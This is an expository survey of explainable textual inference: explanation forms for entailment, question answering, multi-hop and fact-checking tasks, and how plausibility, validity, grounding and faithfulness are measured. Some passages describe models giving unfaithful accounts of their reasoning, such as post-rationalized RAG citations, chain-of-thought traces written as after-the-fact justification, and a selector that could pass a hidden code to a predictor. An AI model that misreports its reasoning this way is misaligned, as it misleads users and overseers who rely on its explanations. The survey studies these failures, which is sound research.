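# Explainable textual inference: explanations for entailment, question answering and multi-hop reasoning

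## Textual inference tasks and what counts as explaining them

Textual inference means drawing conclusions from written text. For example, someone who reads that a bakery sold its last loaf at noon can infer that it had no bread in the afternoon. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science concerned with human language, study textual inference through a few standard tasks in which a system receives some text and returns a label or an answer. In explainable textual inference, the system must also give a reason for its label or answer that a person can read and check.

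### The tasks

Textual entailment, which many papers call natural language inference (NLI), has the simplest form: two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label for the pair is *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* if neither holds. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) used the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field" to teach these labels to the workers who wrote their dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Anyone who accepts the caption should accept "There are animals outdoors" (entailment) and reject "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true, so it is neutral.

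"Follows" has a looser sense here than in logic. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) contrasts it with the strict definition from linguistics, under which sentence A entails sentence B only if B is true in every situation where A is true. NLP researchers ask instead what a typical person would infer. Dagan and colleagues proposed this standard in 2005, according to *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019). They told annotators to accept an inference that was very probable, even if not completely certain. In one of their pairs, the premise is that a research team conducted 60,643 interviews with adults in 14 countries, and the hypothesis is that the team interviewed more than 60,000 adults. The official label is entailment, although a logician could object that the team might have interviewed some people twice.

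The looser standard is surely the sensible one for ordinary language, but it makes labels depend on unstated assumptions. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences are about the same event and neutral otherwise. They dealt with this by having both sentences in a pair describe the same photo. Even so, when they collected five judgements on each of about 57,000 pairs, all five agreed on only 58 percent of the pairs, though at least three agreed on 98 percent. An explanation of a label therefore sometimes has to state the assumption behind it.

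In question answering, the conclusion is an answer rather than a label. Some questions only require looking something up. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) gives the example "Who sang the theme song from Russia With Love?", with a paragraph containing the words "sung by Matt Monro". *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does not count such questions as reasoning, because a system can answer them just by matching them to the text.

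In a multiple-choice question, the system has to choose one of several candidate answers. *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* (Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas, 2021) reproduces a school science question about what would best help a tree survive the heat of a forest fire. The options are thick bark, large leaves, shallow roots and thin trunks.

Answering a multi-hop question requires facts from two or more places, and each fact is a hop. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, give the example "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" The reader has to work out that this person is Thom Yorke and then find his date of birth. It is easy to write questions that only seem multi-hop. "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" mentions two bands, but Yang and colleagues point out that someone who has read only the article on Iron Maiden can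 answer it. "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" requires both articles.

In principle, question answering reduces to entailment. One can join the question and its answer into a statement ("thick bark would best help a tree survive a forest fire"), treat the available facts as premises, and check whether the statement follows. Valentino and colleagues do this to check explanations, while Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) do it to build them in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*.

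### What an explanation looks like

Wiegreffe and Marasović start from a description of explanation as a relation with three places, in which *someone* explains *something* to *someone*. In textual inference the something is a label or an answer, so the explanation answers the question "why is [input] assigned [label]?" The explanation also depends on who gives it and who receives it. An annotator who writes an explanation for a dataset normally gives a reason why the correct label is correct. A model that explains its own output gives, or should give, the reason why it produced that output, which may well be wrong. An explanation for a child needs steps that an adult would find tedious. Dalvi and colleagues had their annotators try to include all the knowledge that a young child would need.

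Wiegreffe and Marasović reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations and sorted them into highlights, free-text explanations and structured explanations. In one of their examples, the premise is that a white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track, the hypothesis is that a white race dog runs around his yard, and the label is contradiction. A highlight marks the parts of the input that account for the label, here words such as "track" and "yard", but the reader must work out why they conflict. The free-text explanation, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard," provides a fact that the label depends on and that neither sentence contains.

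Highlights range from single words to whole paragraphs. An *evidence sentence* is one that a system copies verbatim from a source to support an answer, which makes it easy to check. But Wiegreffe and Marasović note that an absence cannot be highlighted, so a highlight cannot explain why an online comment was labeled as containing no personal attack. A *free-text rationale*, which gives a reason in ordinary language, avoids this problem.

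Structured explanations are also written in ordinary language, but they must follow a set form. Valentino and colleagues quote one for the answer that people can harness differential heating of air to produce electricity. It joins two facts: differential heating of air produces wind, and wind is used for producing electricity. Facts joined in this way form an *evidence chain*. An *entailment tree* also includes the intermediate conclusions between the facts and the answer.

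The *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, which came into wide use after that review, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, observes that researchers introduced it mainly to improve performance, so its role as an explanation is something of a by-product. The model generates a trace *r* from the input *x*, then generates the answer from both *x* and *r*. The trace can therefore influence the answer, unlike a reason written afterwards. However, it may not do so in a given case, and Sun warns that even a coherent trace may be a justification after the fact.

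These forms are recent. In the Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges, which began in 2005 and ran to eight rounds, systems returned only a label. Contradiction became a separate label only in later rounds, and each dataset had fewer than a thousand examples. SNLI, released in 2015, had about 570,000 pairs, enough to train neural networks, but it had no reasons. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had workers write a reason for every pair, and in the same year the HotpotQA dataset supplied supporting sentences for some 113,000 multi-hop questions. EntailmentBank, which Dalvi and colleagues released in 2021, has only 1,840 trees because each took about 20 minutes to construct. From 2022, researchers could get written reasoning with almost no effort by giving a large model a few demonstrations or an instruction, a method called chain-of-thought prompting.

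### Four separate questions

An explanation in any of these forms can be good in one way and bad in another, and much confusion comes from not telling these ways apart. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, *valid* if its conclusion follows from its statements, *grounded* if the source text supports those statements, and *faithful* if it shows how the model actually reached the answer.

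Plausibility is probably the easiest to measure. Researchers can ask people how convincing an explanation is or, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes, compute how closely a model's highlights resemble those of human annotators. A human-approved explanation used as the standard in such a comparison is called a *gold explanation*. Plausibility does harm when a convincing explanation accompanies a wrong answer.

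Validity concerns the argument alone. Valentino and colleagues tested the validity of gold explanations by drawing 100 examples from each of three datasets, translating the premises and conclusions into formal logic, and checking whether the conclusions followed. The conclusions did not follow in an average of 57.66 percent of cases, although one would expect gold explanations to do well. The rates ranged from 37.25 percent for e-SNLI to 74.51 percent for QASC, a set of science questions with two-fact explanations.

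This result is less serious than it sounds, because the test applies the strict standard of logic rather than that of a typical person. Even the race-track explanation fails, since a track that is "not usually" in a yard might be in this one. In 26 percent of cases, the explanation lacked a premise that a reader could reasonably supply (for instance, that if a change in the environment affects something, so does the environment). That leaves nearly 32 percent with a plain logical error or no argument that the annotators could identify. Annotators agreed on only about 72 percent of the examples that two of them judged, so the split is approximate, but the failure rate is still high for material that others use as a standard.

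A valid argument may rest on invented facts, so grounding needs its own check. Suppose a model answers that a museum is open on Mondays and explains that the museum's website lists it as open every day. The answer follows from the explanation, but if the page given to the model contains no opening hours, the explanation is ungrounded. Free-text rationales may also include background knowledge that the premise lacks, as the race-track sentence does. Only statements presented as reporting the input need to be grounded in it. The others need to be checked against another source or common sense.

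Faithfulness, by contrast, cannot be judged by reading the explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and argues that it should be evaluated without human judgement or gold labels. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. It is less clear what should replace human judgement, and Sun still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

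A small invented case may help.

- Premise: No one is in the kitchen.
- Hypothesis: Someone is sleeping in the kitchen.
- The model's label: contradiction.
- The model's explanation: No one is in the kitchen, so no one can be sleeping there.

Most people would find this explanation convincing. Its conclusion follows, even by the strict standard, and it is grounded because it relies on a word-for-word quote of the premise. But suppose the model has only learned from its training data that hypotheses containing "sleeping" tend to be contradictions, and the premise had no effect on its label. It would have given the same label for the premise "A tired cook lies on the kitchen floor with his eyes shut." The explanation would then be true but unfaithful.

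A *shortcut* is a way for a model to reach the right answer without making the intended inference. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work on SNLI in which "nobody" and "sleeping" appeared mostly in contradictions. In that work, a model given only the hypotheses got 67 percent of the labels right, while guessing would get about a third.

Citations, which many readers rely on, can fail in the same way. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe "post-rationalization", in which a model answers from what it learned in training and then cites a passage that happens to agree. They estimate that this affects up to 57 percent of citations. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model and a control that the original lacked. Their model answered questions from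 five passages and cited one passage for each sentence. They copied four words of an answer into a passage the model hadn't cited for it, changed nothing else, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

The citation moved to the altered passage in 9 to 15 percent of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and in about 3 percent on a set based on web pages. Three models trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better, and the experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. A citation that moves is evidence that the model chooses citations by matching words, but it does not establish where the answer came from. Such a citation is therefore a poor guide to the model's process,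 however well the cited passage supports the answer.

### Terms with conflicting senses

Papers in this literature use the same words in incompatible senses. Dalvi and colleagues use "rationale" for a fragment of text that supports an answer, whereas Sun uses it for a free-text reason, which need not contain any words from the source. Wiegreffe and Marasović also report the argument that highlights should not be called rationales at all, because the word implies human-like intention. The term "free-text rationale" avoids most of these problems.

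"Evidence" is ambiguous in a different way. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that in fact-checking it can mean the highlight, which is the explanation itself. In the fact-checking study that Sun describes, it means the input documents, and users see the explanation in addition to them.

The most confusing term is "faithful". Wallat and colleagues note that other researchers use "answer faithfulness" to mean grounding, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar objection to defining faithfulness as agreement with the user's input. Wallat and colleagues also partly mix the two concepts, because they define a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. If a model misreads a passage and then cites it, the citation would count as unfaithful even though it accurately identifies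 the passage the model used. Interpreting any faithfulness score requires knowing what the researchers compared the explanation with. If they compared it with the source text, the score measures grounding.

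## Deciding what the explanation must contain

The text contains part of the reason for an answer, and the reader already knows another part. The explanation has to supply the rest, so its content depends on both the text and the reader.

### What the text leaves unsaid

*A Survey on Explainability in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas, 2020) divides question-answering tasks into extractive and abstractive ones. In an *extractive* task, the question and the passages contain everything needed for the answer, once the reader has worked out what the pronouns refer to and which phrases mean the same thing. In an *abstractive* task, the reader also needs general knowledge that the text lacks.

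In their extractive example, the question is when the father of Erik Watts, an American wrestler, was born. The explanation consists of two passages, one identifying his father as Bill Watts and the other giving Bill Watts's date of birth, May 5, 1939.

Their abstractive question asks for an example of a force that produces heat, and the answer is two sticks getting warm when rubbed together. The explanation takes five general facts: a stick is a kind of object, rubbing together means moving against, friction is a kind of force, friction occurs when the surfaces of two objects move against each other, and friction raises an object's temperature. Friction links the question to the answer, but the word appears in neither, so a search for sentences that share words with them could easily miss the most important fact.

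Thayaparan and colleagues classify 17 datasets with explanations, of which only four are extractive. The explanations do not always suit the task. MultiRC's questions about paragraphs can involve common sense, causes or arithmetic, which makes the task abstractive. But its gold explanations are only sentences from the paragraph, so the reader has to supply much of the inference.

Thayaparan and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of content. A *knowledge-based* explanation consists of facts or rules that connect the question to the answer, as in both examples above. An *operational* explanation is a program whose steps produce the answer when a computer runs it. For the Watts question, the program would find Erik Watts's father and then that man's date of birth. Programs are most useful when the answer needs counting or arithmetic. For example, if the question were how old Watts's father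 was when Erik was born in December 1967, a list of the two birth dates would omit the subtraction.

But the steps alone contain no facts, so someone who sees only the program cannot tell whether May 5, 1939 is right. A program also may not show how the system works. In some systems a small neural network carries out each step, and Thayaparan and colleagues cite a finding that some of these networks did not perform their intended function. Only two of the 17 datasets have operational explanations.

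### How much the reader needs

The school science question about trees and forest fires, whose answer is thick bark, has no single correct explanation. *WorldTree* (Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues, 2018) sets out four levels of detail. A science teacher needs to know only that bark is a protective covering. A fourth-grade student also needs to know that thicker things resist damage better. For a five-year-old, the explanation should add that protecting something means preventing harm, that fire harms trees and that a tree is a living thing. An explanation from first principles also includes the fact that protecting a living thing helps it survive.

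Jansen and colleagues chose a level of detail between an explanation for a five-year-old and one from first principles, because they were writing training data for inference systems. Their explanations have 6.3 facts on average, which is more than most adults would want to read. Dalvi and colleagues, whose entailment trees are just as detailed, separate the derivation (the full line of reasoning from evidence to answer) from the choice of which parts to show. This seems right, because whether a derivation is correct doesn't depend on who reads it, and one can then cut whatever a given reader already knows.

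Fitting an explanation to its reader is hard. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4 answer 400 "why" questions for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Raters who did not know the intended level then judged which level each answer suited. They picked the intended level only about 50 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for answers to 40 questions that the researchers had taken from websites. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better. Its answers for more educated readers were longer and used rarer words, yet readability formulas often put answers for different levels in the same range. In the bark example, by contrast, the levels differ in which facts they include.

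### What each task calls for

For a lookup question, the reader mainly needs to know where the answer is. WikiQA, an early dataset of this kind, marks a single supporting sentence for each of 1,473 questions. But one sentence may be too little. A reader shown only "the theme song was sung by Matt Monro" also needs enough of the surrounding text to tell which film it is about.

An explanation for an entailment label needs to show how the two sentences are related, and a true statement about their subject may not be enough. Camburu and colleagues point out that "A woman is a person" could explain why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park". It could equally explain why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park".

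How much an explanation must cover also depends on the label. For entailment, Camburu and colleagues asked workers to justify every part of the hypothesis that was not in the premise, since one unsupported part is enough to break the entailment. For contradiction, explaining one conflict is enough. For example, a man who holds a stick is using his hands, so he is not empty-handed. Perhaps as a result, about 20 percent of the entailment explanations in their sample were wrong or incomplete, compared with 9 percent for contradiction and 7 percent for neutral. Workers often gave only one of several reasons. Many hypotheses also nearly repeated the premise, so workers could do little except restate it.

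Explaining a neutral label requires stating what information is missing from the premise. In one of Camburu and colleagues' examples, the premise describes a woman standing behind a laughing child in a swing, and the hypothesis is that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The explanation is that "child" does not imply "daughter" and "woman" does not imply "mother", which no highlight can express. In an example from Wiegreffe and Marasović, the premise describes a shirtless man in white shorts, and the hypothesis is that a man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk. The highlighted words include "running on the sidewalk", but the same highlight could also explain a contradiction if the premise described the man as asleep. The reader also needs to know that the premise does not specify what the man is doing.

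Commonsense questions depend on knowledge that people rarely write down. One asks what you are waiting alongside when you are in a reception area, and the options are a motel, a chair, a hospital, people and hotels. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) compares the explanations from two datasets, CoS-E and ECQA. The CoS-E explanation merely combines the question with the correct answer, "people". ECQA also requires reasons against the other options, so its explanation adds that you can't wait along with a motel, hotel, chair or hospital. An explanation should cover this, because a reception area has chairs as well as people and the reader may wonder why "chair" is wrong. But ECQA's explanation only asserts that you can't wait along with a chair, and a better reason would be that a chair does not wait for anything. When the only options are opposites, such as "faster"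 and "slower", a reason for one is also a reason against the other. In other cases the explanation must say why the other options are wrong, which many gold explanations fail to do.

For a multi-hop question, the reader needs the links as well as the facts. HotpotQA supplies supporting sentences without showing how they combine, and a sentence can contain more than the answer requires. In *R4C*, Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019) cite a sentence that conveys both that *Return to Olympus* is an album by Malfunkshun and that Malfunkshun is a rock band. Only the second fact matters to the question. They therefore had workers write only the necessary facts, each as two things and a relation between them.

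Explanations for science questions often need further facts that only connect the others. One question in WorldTree asks what happens as the kinetic energy of water molecules increases, and the answer is that liquid water becomes water vapor. Jansen and colleagues count the definition of boiling as central to the explanation. "Water is a kind of liquid" connects that definition to the question, and "to add means to increase" connects facts that use different words for the same thing. An adult does not need this last kind of fact, but an inference system may. Every extra fact also adds a risk of false connections, as when a system checking whether apples are fruit uses a sentence about Apple computers.

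### Evidence and reasons

*On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2022) argues that "evidence alone does not explain", because it does not show how it leads to the label. In an example from FEVER, a dataset of claims to verify against Wikipedia, the claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The evidence is two sentences, one introducing the album and the other beginning "It was released on July 1, 1997". Tan calls the missing part a *proximal mechanism*. Here, it is that "it" refers to the album and the date modifies "released", so 1997 was the year of release. The mechanism is proximal because it covers only the nearest part of the reasoning, and does not define a year or prove that 1997 is one.

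Tan's other category is *procedure*, a rule that someone could follow step by step. For example, someone could decide whether a sentence describes two people as married by checking whether "and his wife" appears between their names. This works for a sentence about Tom Brady and Gisele Bündchen, but it would wrongly label Paul Reed and Ann Cole as married in "Paul Reed and his wife hired Ann Cole". A person can follow a procedure exactly without understanding why it usually works, just as people use cash machines without knowing how they operate.

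Tan's objection matters more when the evidence leaves more unsaid. Almost any reader can work out what "it" means in the album example, but readers need more help with the sentences about sticks and friction.

Evidence is also easier to check than prose. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people judged claims most accurately when they had a correct explanation from ChatGPT. When the explanation was wrong, their accuracy fell to 35 percent, which is worse than guessing, compared with 54 percent for people who saw retrieved passages instead and 49 percent for people who saw neither. The passages misled people less, though they did not make them good at the task. Some participants trusted a wrong explanation because it quoted the passages, so quoting a source in an explanation is no substitute for showing the source itself.

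People also seem to want the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave each participant eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict and the two documents it was based on. Some participants also received a written explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty. Participants consistently relied on the documents to check the verdicts, with or without a written explanation.

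This suggests that prose should accompany the evidence rather than replace it, but it does not refute Tan. A reader who opens a document and sees how it bears on the claim is working out the mechanism without help.

### One question in four forms

For the question about Erik Watts's father, the evidence sentences are:

- "He is the son of WWE Hall of Famer Bill Watts."
- "William F. Watts Jr. (born May 5, 1939) is an American former professional wrestler…"

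A reader can check within seconds that these words are in the sources, but still has to infer that Bill Watts and William F. Watts Jr. are the same man, which neither sentence states. The clues are the surname, the fact that Bill is short for William, and the rest of the second sentence, which mentions his induction into the Hall of Fame of WWE, a wrestling company.

As linked facts, in the form that Inoue and colleagues use, the explanation would be:

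1. Erik Watts / is the son of / Bill Watts
2. Bill Watts / is the same person as / William F. Watts Jr.
3. William F. Watts Jr. / was born on / May 5, 1939

Now the identity has a line of its own, and the reader can check each link separately.

A free-text rationale might read, "Erik Watts's father is Bill Watts, whose full name is William F. Watts Jr. and who was born on May 5, 1939." This form is the quickest to read and makes the argument easy to follow, but the reader must find a source for each part.

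An entailment tree adds the intermediate conclusion. In the notation of Dalvi and colleagues, "&" means "and" and the arrow means "entails":

- fact 1 & fact 2 → conclusion 1: Erik Watts's father is William F. Watts Jr.
- conclusion 1 & fact 3 → answer: Erik Watts's father was born on May 5, 1939.

The tree lets a reader who doubts the answer check each step and find the one that doesn't follow. This is hardly worth the effort when an explanation has two steps, but it helps when there are ten.

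Suppose the system had found an article about a different William Watts and given his date of birth. Both evidence sentences would be genuine quotations, and a hurried reader might accept them. In the rationale, the mistake would be easy to miss in the words "whose full name is". The linked facts would show it most clearly, because the false fact would be listed without a source. The tree would include the same false fact among its leaves, but each of its steps would still follow. Even when all four forms are correct, the model may have produced the date from its training rather than from the facts shown.

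### Choosing a form

Sun concludes that no single form of explanation is sufficient for all tasks. A workable rule is to choose the simplest form that can express everything the intended reader would otherwise have to fill in. The table applies this rule to the main tasks. The sizes are the numbers of examples with explanations, mostly from the lists that Wiegreffe and Marasović compiled. SciFact, in the last row, contains scientific claims.

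| Task | What is unsaid | Suitable form | Main datasets and sizes | How to check the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup question | Where the answer is | Evidence sentence | WikiQA (1,473) | Find the sentence in the source and see whether it contains the answer |
| Entailment or contradiction label | How the two sentences are related | Free-text rationale | e-SNLI (about 569,000, including neutral pairs) | For entailment, look for parts of the hypothesis left unexplained; for contradiction, see whether the details really conflict |
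| Neutral label | What the premise leaves open | Free-text rationale | e-SNLI | Look for the supposedly missing detail in the premise |
| Commonsense question | Everyday knowledge and why the other options fail | Free-text rationale | CoS-E (10,962), ECQA (10,962) | Try the same reason on each of the other options |
| Multi-hop question about documents | How the facts connect | Evidence chain | HotpotQA (112,779, sentences without links), R4C (4,588) | Find support for every link, including any claim that two names belong to one person |
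| Science question | General facts and how they combine | Evidence chain or entailment tree | QASC (9,980), WorldTree (1,680), EntailmentBank (1,840) | Check that each fact is true, then that each step follows |
| Claim to verify against documents | Where the evidence is and how it bears on the claim | Evidence sentences with a short rationale | FEVER (about 136,000), SciFact (995) | Read the evidence first and reach a verdict before reading the rationale |

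The rule works better for individual questions than for whole datasets, because some questions in multi-hop datasets need only one passage. For those questions, a chain would add links that the answer does not depend on.

Sometimes sentences cannot adequately express an explanation. Jansen and colleagues left out about a fifth of their science questions because the explanations required spatial, mathematical or other specialized knowledge that did not fit their format. In other cases, nobody knows the unstated reasons. Tan gives the example of predicting a tweet's popularity. The correct label comes from what happened afterwards, and a person who guesses it may not know why it is right. People may be unable to give the underlying reason even for judgements they make easily, such as that one should not slap a stranger.

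The rule also applies only when the reader wants to know why the answer is correct. A developer who wants to know why a model gave that answer may need an explanation that includes a shortcut the model used, such as relying on the word "sleeping" in a hypothesis, even though the shortcut would not belong in a good argument for the label.

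## Selecting the sentences that contain the answer

For a lookup question or a claim to verify, the best explanation is usually a sentence or two quoted from the source. To produce it, a system retrieves passages, selects the sentences relevant to the question, answers, and shows the reader those sentences with the answer.

Many systems retrieve passages with BM25, a formula that ranks them by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Khan and Bhuyan, for instance, split their documents into passages of roughly 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and kept the top five for each question. For the earlier question about who sang the theme song from *Russia With Love*, selection then narrows the retrieved passages to the sentence ending "sung by Matt Monro", which the system should show with the article's title.

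Checking a claim works the same way, with the claim as the search query and a verdict as the answer. If the search finds nothing for or against the claim, the verdict is "not enough information" and there is no sentence to show. In that case, it is probably most useful to show the reader a list of the passages searched.

### What annotators marked

The main datasets differ in how much text the annotators marked and in why they marked it.

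| Dataset | Task | What annotators marked |
|---|---|---|
| WikiQA | Answer a question from Wikipedia | One sentence containing the answer |
| Natural Questions | Answer a real user's question from a Wikipedia page | One paragraph, and a short answer where there is one |
| MultiRC | Judge possible answers to a question about a paragraph | The sentences needed for the question |
| FEVER | Verify a claim against Wikipedia | The sentences that support or refute the claim |
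| SciFact | Verify a scientific claim | One to three sentences, chosen by experts |
| QED | Explain an answer from Natural Questions | One sentence, with links between its phrases and the question's |

A reader given a paragraph from Natural Questions must still find the sentence that contains the answer. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, MultiRC's creators marked sentences to check that each question needed several of them, not to provide explanations. The marks are also attached to each question rather than to an answer, so a true answer and a false one have the same marked sentences.

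A QED explanation gives the selected sentence and also records which of its phrases refer to the same things as phrases in the question. For the *Russia With Love* question, it records that "the theme song" in the sentence is the theme song in the question, so "sung by Matt Monro" answers "who sang". This distinguishes choosing a sentence that doesn't answer the question from choosing one that answers it for a different film, two mistakes that look alike when only the sentence is quoted. QED is small, with 8,991 examples, which its creators annotated themselves.

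People largely agree on which sentences to mark. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) put seven datasets with human highlights into a common format, and members of their team re-marked some of the documents. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.85 for FEVER and 0.73 for MultiRC, although the FEVER check covered only 24 documents. Overlap with gold sentences is therefore a reasonable measure of plausibility. The usual overlap score, F1, combines precision (the share of the selected text that is gold) with recall (the share of the gold text that the system selected).

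### Training a selector on gold sentences

The most direct design is to train a model on the gold marks to decide whether to select each sentence. In one of DeYoung and colleagues' systems, a second model then answered from the selected sentences alone. Both models were versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. The selections had an F1 of 0.81 with the gold text on FEVER, but only 0.41 on MultiRC, whose questions need several sentences.

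This training makes the selections resemble human ones, at least on similar data, but it does not make the answer depend on them. If the answering model reads the whole passage, it could take its answer from other sentences even when the selector picks exactly the one a person would. The selection is guaranteed to limit what the answer can draw on only when the answering model sees no other part of the passage.

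A recent entailment system falls between these cases. Popovič and Färber (2025) describe it in *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass*. They gave a language model the correct label for each example in existing datasets, so it only had to mark the spans that support the label. They then trained a smaller model to select spans and label each one. In one example, the hypothesis is that Toronto Sun Publishing acquired the *Ottawa Sun* in the late nineties, and the span that contradicts it gives the year as 1988. The system can return "contradiction" only if at least one span contradicts the hypothesis, so a reader can trace such a verdict to particular words. But words outside the span can still affect the result, because the model reads the whole premise before it labels any span and also makes an overall judgement that must agree with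 the spans.

### Answering from the selection alone

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, showed that a system could learn to select without any gold selections. One model chooses words from a text, and a second predicts the answer from those words only. They tested the idea on beer reviews, where the answer was the rating a reviewer gave for, say, the beer's appearance. During training, the two models together minimize this cost:

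cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of words selected) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected words)

The squared error is small when the selected words are enough to predict the rating. The other terms, whose weights λ₁ and λ₂ the researchers set, are smaller when the selection is short and made up of unbroken phrases. Each word is either selected or not, so the system can't adjust its choices gradually. Instead, it samples several selections and makes those with a lower sum of these terms more likely in future.

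For a beer with five stars for appearance, a good selection would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". On about 1,000 reviews with human labels, 96 percent of the words selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance. A method based on attention, the weights a neural network gives to different words, reached 81 percent. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that the beer dataset has since been retracted.

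The design guarantees that the second model never receives the unselected words. DeYoung and colleagues therefore call such selections inherently faithful, though they note in a footnote that this assumes the models are independent.

That assumption matters because the selector sees the full text. Suppose it infers each beer's rating from the full review, then selects the word "very" for every five-star beer and "a" for every one-star beer. The second model, which trains alongside it, can learn this code and predict the ratings perfectly. The explanation would correctly identify the words the second model used, but they would reveal nothing about why the beer got its rating. A real code would probably be less obvious, such as a preference for certain punctuation. *FR* (2022) describes a related problem, in which the second model learns to rely on uninformative text that the selector happens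 to provide.

Accurate answers do not rule this out. When DeYoung and colleagues trained a system of this kind on FEVER without gold selections, its verdicts scored 0.718, but its selections had zero overlap with the human ones. Training with gold selections raised the overlap to 0.234 and left the verdict score almost unchanged at 0.719. This shows that a system can do equally well on the task with very different evidence, though it doesn't prove that the system used a code.

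Training the second model separately, on sentences that people marked, prevents it from learning a code. Even then, the guarantee covers only the second step. A selector might predict from a claim's wording that it is false and then select a sentence that seems to refute it, so that the verdict determines the selection.

### Selecting the most convincing sentences

In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) had "agents" compete to persuade a "judge" model by selecting sentences from a passage. They first trained the judge to answer multiple-choice questions about passages, then assigned each answer option to an agent, which looked for the sentence that would most raise the judge's probability for that option. Some agents tried every sentence on the judge, while others learned to predict its output.

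An agent that tries every sentence always finds the one that best persuades the judge when shown alone. This does not show that the judge relied on that sentence when it read the whole passage, or that the answer is right, since wrong options get agents too.

The researchers also tested the sentences on people, using 100 questions from RACE, a set of English exams with four options per question. People who saw no sentence picked the right answer 52.5 percent of the time and any given wrong answer 15.8 percent of the time. When the best agent quoted a sentence to defend an answer, people picked that answer 74.6 percent of the time if it was right and 31.1 percent of the time if it was wrong. People thus chose a wrong answer nearly twice as often when the agent defended it, although the quoted sentences contained nothing false. Sentences chosen by people for the same purpose had almost identical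 effects.

Showing the best evidence for the rival answers too is a sensible precaution. In another of their experiments, people who saw evidence for every option answered accurately after reading only about a fifth of the passage.

### Measuring whether the selection mattered

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores for faithfulness, which ask what happens when the model loses the selected text and when it has only that text. Let x be the full input, r the selection, j the class the model predicts from x, and p_j the probability it gives that class:

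- comprehensiveness = p_j(x) − p_j(x without r)
- sufficiency = p_j(x) − p_j(r)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because removing the evidence should weaken the model's prediction, but for sufficiency a low score is good.

Here is an invented example. The claim is that the Calder Bridge opened in 1932, and the passage has four sentences:

1. The Calder Bridge crosses the river north of the town.
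2. It opened in 1932.
3. Its arches are made of local stone.
4. A plaque at one end commemorates the opening in 1932.

The annotator marked sentence 2, and the system selects sentence 2, so the overlap is perfect. The model gives these probabilities for "supported":

| Text the model reads | Probability |
|---|---|
| Whole passage | 0.96 |
| Sentence 2 alone | 0.91 |
| Passage without sentence 2 | 0.93 |
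| Passage without sentences 2 and 4 | 0.48 |

Sufficiency is 0.96 − 0.91 = 0.05, which is good, but comprehensiveness is only 0.96 − 0.93 = 0.03. Comprehensiveness is low because sentence 4 contains the same date, and the last row shows that the model's confidence falls sharply only when both sentences are removed. The first three rows would be the same if the last figure were 0.94, but then the date in the passage would hardly matter, and the model might be relying on its memory or on the wording of the claim.

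The annotator had no reason to mark sentence 4, because instructions to annotators usually ask for enough evidence rather than all of it, as Wiegreffe and Marasović point out. Gold selections of this kind also penalize a system that finds all the evidence. Selecting sentences 2 and 4 would raise comprehensiveness to 0.48 but lower the F1 from 1 to 0.67, because sentence 4 would count as wrong. A fair test needs annotators who mark all the evidence, which DeYoung and colleagues arranged for parts of three datasets. It isn't always clear whether a dataset's marks are complete. DeYoung and colleagues treat FEVER's as more or less complete, while Wiegreffe and Marasović cite researchers who expect them to be incomplete.

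Overlap and comprehensiveness also rank methods differently on real data. For movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared three ways of scoring how important each word was to a model. Attention matched the human marks best but had the lowest comprehensiveness, 0.129. LIME, which alters the input many times and records how the output changes, matched the human marks worst but had the highest comprehensiveness, 0.187. The comprehensiveness comparison somewhat favors LIME, since LIME and comprehensiveness both depend on altering the input.

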